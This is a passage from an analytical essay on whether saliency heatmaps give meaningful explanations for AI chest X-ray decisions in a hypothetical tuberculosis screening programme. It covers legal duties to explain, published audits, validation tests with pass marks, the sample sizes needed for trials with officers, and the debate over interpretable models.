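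In the United Kingdom, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote the rules on significant decisions taken without meaningful human involvement. The public body must give the person affected information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. As in the EU, much depends on whether the official's involvement is meaningful. An official who only confirms what a red patch on a heatmap seems to show may not be meaningfully involved.

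### A heatmap measured against these duties

Suppose the programme sends the woman a letter containing her X-ray with the heatmap and a sentence saying that the coloured area led to her recall. The table compares the information in this letter with what she would need to know to contest the decision.

| Her question | What the heatmap shows | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Where did the software find something? | A region, if the map is faithful | The region, with evidence that her score depends on it |
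| What did it find there? | Nothing definite, since the patch covers a shadow, part of the collar bone and the letter R | "A faint shadow in the lung" |
| How high did I have to score? | Nothing | "The cut-off is 0.5, and your score was 0.71" |
| What rule led from the score to the recall? | Nothing | "We recall everyone above the cut-off who is not already on treatment" |
| What would have changed the result? | Nothing | "Without the shadow, your score would have been 0.20" |

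The programme can easily supply the cut-off and the rule, because it chose them. The other answers require work on the model, and a wrong answer is worse than none. If the letter gives the shadow as the reason for the score, but the hospital's marker produced it, she will try to prove that the shadow is an old scar, and the error she could have exposed will stay in the system.

The 2025 judgment refers to the procedure and principles "actually applied", so an explanation has to be true of the system that produced the result. This is close to what researchers mean by faithfulness. A heatmap that looks right to a doctor but does not match what the model used would have the same defect as the information CK received.

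CK's case also suggests that weights alone are not enough. She knew that the company had weighted certain data equally, and the Austrian court still found the explanation insufficient. A heatmap is also a table of weights, but it is less informative because the woman sees only that some pixels scored higher than others in the same image, while CK knew what kinds of data the company had used. This argument is by analogy, since CK's case concerned a credit score, not an image.

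Telling people what would have changed the result is probably the most useful part of the judgment for image models, but it is hard to apply to images. In a credit assessment, the data have names, such as income or address, and a person can understand what a different value would mean. The data in an X-ray are pixel values, and "if these 400 pixels had been darker" explains nothing. Someone first has to identify a feature that the woman can recognise and then change it in the image. Even then, knowing what would change the score doesn't tell her what she can do. She can't remove a shadow from her lung, though she can show that it has a harmless cause.

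### The case for heatmaps in human review

A defender of heatmaps can reply that this comparison sets too high a standard, because the law requires reasons for the decision, not an account of how the network works. If a radiologist looks at the place the heatmap marks, sees a shadow typical of tuberculosis and writes that down, the patient gets a reason she can contest. The heatmap served its purpose by directing the radiologist's attention, just as a colleague might point at a film without explaining how he noticed something. The GDPR also encourages "visualisation" where appropriate, and a picture may be easier to understand than a paragraph of medical terms, particularly for someone who reads the local language poorly.

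This is a good argument when the reviewer can judge the image independently and is free to disagree. Gaube and colleagues' result for non-radiologist physicians gives it some support. The argument is much weaker for the officer in the van, who can't tell a scar from an infection. If he writes "shadow in the upper lung" because that is where the red patch was, he is presenting a guess about the model as a human finding. Even clinicians often accept wrong outputs that come with a heatmap, as the studies of biased models showed.

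Even a radiologist's own reasons would not fully meet Article 86 where it applies, because the person can also ask what part the AI system played. The answer might be that the software selected her film from several thousand, that the radiologist then reached a finding independently, and that nobody looks at films below the cut-off. A heatmap adds little to that answer, which depends on how the programme organises its work.

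Neither Article 86 nor the 2025 judgment mentions heatmaps, so both leave open whether one could form part of a sufficient explanation. A court could reasonably accept a heatmap as an illustration of reasons stated in words. Accepting one in place of those reasons would be harder to justify, and so would accepting one at all if the public body had no evidence that the colours showed which parts of the image the model used.

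## Validation before a public body relies on heatmaps

The evidence a public body needs depends on how it will use heatmaps. A developer who uses them to look for shortcuts can tolerate false leads because she can check each suspicion by editing images. An officer who closes a file because the highlighted area looks wrong is acting without that check. The table lists four uses and the claim a public body makes by adopting each one.

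| Use | Claim | Test | Example of a pass mark | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking a model during development | Heatmaps lead developers to shortcuts | Reviewers inspect maps from models with and without a planted shortcut, without knowing which is which | They suspect at least 80% of the shortcut models and at most 10% of the others | Developers look for shortcuts by editing images, and nobody cites the maps as evidence that the model is sound |
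| Helping an officer find an area to inspect | The map marks the disease more often than a guess from anatomy would | Hit rate on local films with outlined disease, compared with a template of typical positions | At least 15 percentage points above the template | No map, or software trained specifically to locate disease |
| Helping an officer judge whether the model is wrong | Officers catch more of the model's errors with the map | A randomised trial that includes wrong outputs | More errors caught (95% interval above 0), and a loss of less than 5 percentage points in the share of sick people recalled | Officers see the score without the map |
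| Giving reasons to the person affected | The feature named in the letter raised this person's score | Edits of that feature on this person's film, with control edits | Removing the feature takes the score below the cut-off, and no control edit changes it by more than 0.05 | The letter names no feature as the model's reason, and a qualified reader examines the film and gives her own |

Validating heatmaps for one use does not validate them for another. For example, heatmaps that help officers find the right part of the lung may not help them notice a false alarm.

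The public body should write down the test and the pass mark before anyone runs it. In the breast MRI study by Poolpol and colleagues, the same Grad-CAM maps looked useless or good depending on what filled the masked pixels, so a vendor who can choose the test afterwards has a fair chance of finding one that makes its maps look good.

The comparisons with chance, thresholds fixed in advance and separate reviews of errors in this scheme appear in published audits, and the US device regulator recommends monitoring after release. The division into four uses, the pass marks and the withdrawal rule below are inferences from the experiments described so far. A programme with different costs should choose different numbers.

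### Published audits

Developers can learn the technical checks from *When Explanations Lie*, a tutorial for students of medical imaging that demonstrates them on a small pneumonia classifier. The checks include random weights, shuffled labels, planted markers and deletion curves. The tutorial presents them as a way to debug a model before clinical use and warns that a useful debugging signal does not prove clinical validity.

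Audits of finished models often cover only correct outputs. In *PulmoX-Net*, a paper on a chest X-ray classifier, clinicians reviewed 100 heatmaps from films that the model had classified correctly, and judged that 95% matched the expected abnormality at least partly. The review included no heatmaps from misclassified films, so it can't show whether those look worse, as they would need to for heatmaps to help an officer recognise errors.

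Zain and colleagues designed their 2026 audit to examine errors separately. They generated 1,528 Integrated Gradients heatmaps for three networks, on chest X-rays where at least two of three radiologists agreed on the box around a finding. The audit treats two kinds of error differently:

- When a network reported the wrong disease, they compared the heat on the abnormal region with the amount expected by chance.
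- When a network missed a disease, they called the miss "attentive" if the heatmap nevertheless marked the finding, and "blind" if it didn't.

For the wrong diseases, the heat on real abnormalities exceeded chance by 9.8%. For one network, 51.4% of the misses were attentive, including every enlarged heart it missed. A reviewer who checked only whether the map marked something abnormal would have approved many of these errors. Even on correct predictions, at most about 15% of the heat fell inside the radiologists' boxes.

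The audit has gaps that a screening programme would need to fill. It used one public collection, and its rule for choosing which class to explain excluded consolidation, a common sign of tuberculosis. Zain and colleagues describe their results as a warning signal, not as evidence that a model is ready for use.

Photographs of surgical wounds gave a similar result, though with very few cases. In *Artificial Intelligence-Enhanced Remote Monitoring After Cardiac Surgery*, a model missed four inflamed wounds, even though its heatmaps for those photographs were about twice as concentrated on the wound as a uniform map would be. All four photographs came from one patient.

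In *endoExplain*, Alcaraz Machado and Rodríguez Blanco (2026) offer the most explicit protocol, which is for models that detect polyps in colonoscopy images. They fixed a score threshold of 0.90 in advance and compared five heatmap methods with random maps and a blob in the centre of the image. The peak of the heatmap missed the polyp in 4.1% of the 172 images above the threshold with one method and 62.2% with another, although the model and its outputs were the same. They also chose example pictures by a written rule, so they could not pick the most attractive ones.

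Their protocol also exposed a problem with the model. It did very well on the test images, but 149 of the 155 positive ones showed polyps that doctors had already lifted with dye. The model recognised 98% of these but only two of the six ordinary polyps. Counting the positive images by source revealed this problem, which an audit of the heatmaps alone might have missed.

### Heatmaps as error detectors at a new hospital

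Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested the third use in the table without human readers. They trained two networks on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and ran them on other films from there, on films from Stanford and on films from two hospitals in Hanoi. For each finding that a network reported, they measured how strongly the heatmap concentrated on the chest:

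$$E = \frac{\text{share of the heat inside the chest}}{\text{share of the image that the chest covers}}$$

They used the AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing, to measure how reliably $E$ was higher for correct reports than for wrong ones. They did the same for the model's confidence, measured as the score's distance from the cut-off. The table gives the results for the convolutional network with Grad-CAM.

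| | NIH | Stanford | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of reported findings that were wrong | 64% | 47% | 57% |
| Error detection by heatmap ($E$) | 0.484 | 0.487 | 0.618 |
| Error detection by confidence | 0.646 | 0.607 | 0.685 |

The heatmaps gave clear information about errors only in Hanoi, and even there they gave less than confidence did. After allowing for confidence, maps that concentrated more on the chest were associated with slightly more errors on the NIH films but fewer in Hanoi. An error detector that combined heatmaps with confidence and learned its weights from NIH films therefore did worse in Hanoi than one without heatmaps. Relearning the weights from Hanoi films brought no clear gain for reported findings.

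Much of the reversal probably came from differences in which diseases the network reported at each hospital. Chapagai and colleagues give a reason why the maps help so little. A confident false alarm comes from strong evidence for a disease, and that evidence lies in the chest, just as it does in a real case. In this type of network, Grad-CAM also uses the same numbers as the score, so it is hardly an independent check on it.

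The study reduced each map to one number, and an officer might notice something in a map that the number doesn't reflect, so the study can't replace a trial with officers. But it shows that a public body shouldn't assume that a relation between heatmaps and errors at one hospital will hold at another.

### Guidance from the US device regulator

The US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), advises manufacturers to manage medical AI throughout its life. Its chapters cover performance tests, the user interface and monitoring, and an appendix covers usability. It also suggests collecting evidence on whether a device benefits people similarly across race, ethnicity, sex and age, and encourages the use of consensus standards the agency recognises. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the agency also wants people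 other than the direct users to understand how to interpret the outputs.

The draft is not binding, and the final version is a B-list topic on an FDA planning list. The draft also concerns what a manufacturer submits for the whole device. A programme that buys an approved product still has to find out whether its own officers decide better with the heatmap.

### Testing the version in use on local films

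In the invented screening programme, the first step is to freeze everything that affects what the officer sees, including the model version, the cut-off of 0.5, the heatmap method and its settings, the colour scale, and the mask that hides colours outside the lungs.

Results for a similar product are a poor substitute for testing the product itself. Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues tested 11 heatmap methods on photographs and ten collections of medical images, and the ranking of the methods changed significantly with the type of network. Jaheen found that the adjusted gaps between dense and non-dense breasts varied as much between training runs of one network as between different networks. Changes to the display matter too. In *Cross-modal triage network* (2026), one radiologist graded 116 heatmaps for agreement with the disease. After feedback on readability led to new colours, the same radiologist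 regraded only 12 of them.

Next, the programme collects films and sputum results from people screened in its own vans. It needs to include people with low scores so that it can count the infections the model misses. If 1% of the people screened have tuberculosis, finding 200 cases requires screening about 20,000 people. To make up a shortfall, films of confirmed patients from the vans' earlier rounds would be safer than hospital films. With hospital films, the sick and healthy images would come from different sources, which is how the COVID-19 models learned their shortcuts. The programme should also ask the vendor for digital fingerprints of the model's training images so that it can remove any duplicates.

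The programme should check the model's cut-off before testing its heatmaps. When Chapagai and colleagues moved their convolutional network to Stanford with its original cut-offs, the share of fluid-filled lungs (oedema) it detected fell from 42% to under 1%, although it still ranked patients reasonably well. If something similar happened in the vans, the programme would need to set a new cut-off before testing the heatmaps.

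A technician then replaces the side marker on 300 films from 300 different people. A film fails if this alone moves its score across the cut-off. Suppose none does. If the true failure rate were $p$, the probability of this result would be $(1-p)^{300}$, which is still about 5% when $p$ is 1%:

$$(1 - 0.01)^{300} \approx 0.05$$

The result is compatible with a failure rate of about 1%, or 500 people a year in a programme that screens 50,000. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% with the same confidence takes about 3,000 films without a failure. Several films of one person don't count as separate cases, because the model is likely to treat them alike.

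For the second use, helping officers find an area to inspect, radiologists outline the disease on the 200 tuberculosis films. The evaluators score the real heatmaps alongside several null maps, which contain no information about what the model found in that person's film:

- a template of typical lesion positions from other patients
- another patient's heatmap
- the output of an edge detector
- a heatmap from a copy of the model with random weights.

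Suppose the real heatmap hits the disease on 120 films (60%) and the template on 84 (42%). The difference of 18 percentage points exceeds the example pass mark of 15. But if only the heatmap hits on 66 of the films and only the template on 30, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 9 to 27 points. The programme therefore also needs to decide in advance whether the mark applies to the estimate, in which case this heatmap passes, or to the lower end of the interval, in which case it fails.

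### Comparing subgroups

The programme also has to use the same films to check whether the heatmaps work for all groups of people. People with scars from earlier tuberculosis are an obvious group to check because their films show shadows that may be harmless. If only 40 of the 200 films come from this group, a hit rate of 50% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 35% to 65%, which is too wide to be of much use. The programme would then have to recruit more people with these scars.

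The public body should use the same cut-off for all groups when it compares them. *Explainable AI for chest radiographs* (Haupt, Jolkver and Schwerk, 2026) did this for women and men in a pneumonia test set with equal numbers of each, and found modest differences in the model's performance in favour of men. *Are Explanations Faithful Across Skin Tones?* compared the faithfulness of heatmaps for skin images and found that the gaps between skin tones depended heavily on the network and the faithfulness measure.

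Two groups may receive maps of different quality even when a study finds no statistically significant gap, because a small study can miss even a large one. Jaheen therefore used an equivalence test, which treats a gap in hit rates as negligible only if its whole 90% interval lies within 10 percentage points of zero. The screening programme could adopt the same rule.

### A trial with officers

Before officers see any heatmaps, the programme can run a silent trial, in which the software processes new films while staff decide as usual. *Responsible artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (Fahad, Sadib and colleagues, 2026) recommends silent trials before clinical use. A silent trial can reveal technical faults and local errors, but not how officers react to a red patch.

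To test whether heatmaps help officers catch the model's errors, the programme randomly assigns officers to see either the score alone or the score with the heatmap. Officers in this programme look only at films that score above 0.5, so they can catch false alarms but not infections that the model misses. The trial therefore needs high-scoring films of healthy people, including some where a planted marker produced the score, as well as films of people who have tuberculosis.

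Suppose officers catch 60% of the false alarms with the score alone, and the programme wants to know if the heatmap reduces this to 50%. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting such a fall, the number of decisions in each arm is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \,\big[\,0.6 \times 0.4 + 0.5 \times 0.5\,\big]}{(0.6 - 0.5)^2} \approx 385$$

A rise from 50% to 60% takes the same number. All 385 must be decisions about false alarms, and the formula assumes that they are independent. They aren't if each officer makes many, because some officers are more suspicious than others. With $m$ decisions per officer and a correlation of $\rho$ between the decisions of one officer, $n$ has to grow by the factor

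$$1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

If each officer judges 20 false alarms and $\rho$ is 0.05, the factor is 1.95 and each arm needs about 750 decisions, or 38 officers. If $\rho$ is 0.10, each arm needs about 56 officers. The trial should also spread these decisions over many films, since a result from only 20 films might depend on peculiarities of those films.

The trial also has to show that officers with a heatmap don't dismiss more people who are ill. If officers without a heatmap recall 95% of ill people, ruling out a fall of 5 percentage points takes about 300 decisions per arm before the adjustment for repeated decisions. If each officer judges 20 films of ill people, 38 officers per arm are enough for this comparison too. The trial then has 76 officers, who each judge 40 films in total.

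A small programme doesn't have 76 officers, so it could have each officer judge some films with the heatmap and others without it. This keeps differences between officers out of the comparison. But officers may carry habits from one condition to the other, and results from a dozen people are weak evidence of how other officers would perform.

Even if the heatmap passes, the programme must still decide whether to show it. Suppose 1,000 people score above the cut-off and 100 of them have tuberculosis. If the heatmap raises the share of false alarms that officers catch from 50% to 60%, it spares 90 healthy people a sputum test. If it also lowers the share of sick people recalled from 95% to 93%, two more people go home with an untreated infection. This 2-point drop is within the example limit of 5 points, but that limit may be too generous for an infectious disease. A limit of 2 points would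 be safer, but testing against it would require about 1,900 decisions per arm, even without the adjustment.

The fourth use doesn't require a trial with officers, but each letter that gives the model's reason requires edits of that person's film. If the programme lacks the resources to do this for everyone, it could make the edits on request. The standard letter would then state the score, the cut-off and the rule, along with the findings of a qualified reader if one has examined the film.

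### Updates, records and withdrawal

A vendor's update can invalidate earlier validation results. Ballard Spahr's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* explains that, in the United States, a manufacturer with an approved change plan can update its AI software without a new application for each change the plan covers. Yoo (2025), in *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP*, dates the final guidance on these plans to 18 August 2025. A public body therefore can't assume the regulator has reviewed each new version separately. Its contract should require the vendor to give notice of every change to the model, the cut-off or the display.

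After each change, the programme reruns its local films and repeats the marker test and the comparison with null maps. It should withhold some of the films from the vendor, who could otherwise tune the product to them. If the new heatmaps differ from the old ones by more than an agreed amount, or if the display has changed, the programme also has to repeat the officer trial.

Routine monitoring misses the infections that officers dismiss, because people whose files they close don't take a sputum test. The programme could offer the test to a random tenth of these people to estimate how many infections the officers dismiss.

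The programme could also mix archived films with known results into the officers' queues, as long as nobody receives a letter because of them. Suppose officers caught 60% of false alarms in the trial. Each quarter they judge 100 archived false alarms, and the programme withdraws the heatmap if they catch 50 or fewer. If they still catch 60% on average, the chance of an unnecessary withdrawal is about 3% per quarter, or roughly 10% per year. That seems acceptable because officers can carry on with the score alone. If the rate has fallen to 50%, the chance of withdrawal is 54% in a single quarter and about 96% over four quarters.

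A fall in this rate may have other causes, such as tired officers. If the programme leaves the heatmap off in a random share of sessions, it can check whether the rate has fallen in those sessions too.

The programme should withdraw the heatmap immediately in some cases, such as when the vendor changes the display without notice or the software shows one person's heatmap on another's film. If the marker test fails, the score itself is unreliable, so the programme has to stop using the model, not just the heatmap, until someone fixes it.

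Validation requires records. Alcaraz Machado and Rodríguez Blanco attach the model version, heatmap method, threshold and other settings to every result, and their software rejects mixed or duplicate entries. A screening programme would also need to store the film, the score, the heatmap exactly as the officer saw it, the decision and the reason for it. If a woman asks a year later why she was recalled, the current version of the software may no longer produce the same heatmap.

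### Tested accuracy without a heatmap

If a heatmap fails the officer trial, officers see the score with no explanation. Some critics would leave out the explanation from the start. Ghassemi and colleagues argued in 2021 that current explanation methods can't provide reassurance about individual patients, and recommended thorough validation of the model instead. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) summarise the argument in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*. In their summary, explanations can help people study how a model behaves in general, but a user who sees one case often can't tell whether its explanation makes sense and falls back on intuition. Other critics add that doctors prescribe drugs whose mechanism nobody understands if trials have shown that they work.

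Cinà and colleagues reply that a public body can demand both validation and explanations. Trials often leave out the kinds of people who later use a product, and their results go out of date, so users who can question individual outputs may notice problems the trial missed. They also reject the comparison with drugs, arguing that hospitals let only specialists operate X-ray machines because someone has to recognise when the machine goes wrong.

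This is a reasonable defence of explanations in general, but a weak one for heatmaps. Cinà and colleagues concede that Ghassemi's objection applies to images, where a marked region lacks the clear meaning of a high glucose value in a patient's record. *Clinical deployment environments* accepts that explanations can't yet establish whether an individual recommendation is correct, and defends them mainly as tools for developers, risk managers and auditors. Those uses fit the first row of the table better than the third.

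There is also evidence that heatmaps can help. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) cites a study by Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists identified lung lesions 4.7 percentage points more accurately with heatmaps than with the model's output alone. The radiologists were more likely to follow correct predictions and to overrule wrong ones, which is what the third use requires. But they could read the films themselves, and the study with deliberately biased models found that heatmaps gave no significant protection even to clinicians.

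Ghassemi and colleagues seem to have the better starting point for the officer in the van, which is to provide no heatmap unless a trial shows that it helps. Relying on tested accuracy still requires local work from the programme, as the failed cut-offs at Stanford show. It also leaves the woman without a reason she can contest, so the programme would have to provide one in another way.

### Models built to be interpretable

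Rudin argued in 2019 that public bodies and hospitals should avoid the problem by using models that people can understand without a separate explanation. In her view, a post hoc explanation has to be wrong somewhere. If it matched the original model completely, it would be equal to that model, and nobody would need the original. She also objects that a heatmap shows only which parts of an image a network is using.

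Hatherley and colleagues answer that an imperfect explanation can still be useful, since scientists learn from simplified models that are literally false and people rely on experts whose stated reasons don't match how they reached their judgement. They suggest reducing over-reliance by making users record their own judgement before they see the model's recommendation.

Rudin's argument shows that a heatmap can't be a complete account of a network, but it doesn't rule out a narrower claim that is true, such as "without the shadow, your score would have been 0.20". The comparison with human experts is weaker than it looks, because a patient can ask a radiologist to defend her reasons but can't ask a heatmap to do so.

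An interpretable model for tuberculosis might score named findings, such as a shadow at the top of the lung or fluid around it, and add up the scores using weights that anyone can read. The findings and their weights could then be listed in the letter to the woman. But a deep network would probably still have to detect the shadow, and it could report "shadow" because of the hospital's marker, so the programme would have to run the same marker test on each finding.

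It is often unclear how much accuracy a programme would lose by using such a model. Cinà and colleagues point to simple models that match complex ones, but their examples predict strokes and reoffending from named variables, not from images. The programme can measure the difference by asking vendors for both kinds of model and testing them on the same local films. It should decide beforehand how large a loss it would accept, given that each percentage point of sensitivity lost means ten more missed cases among 1,000 people with tuberculosis.
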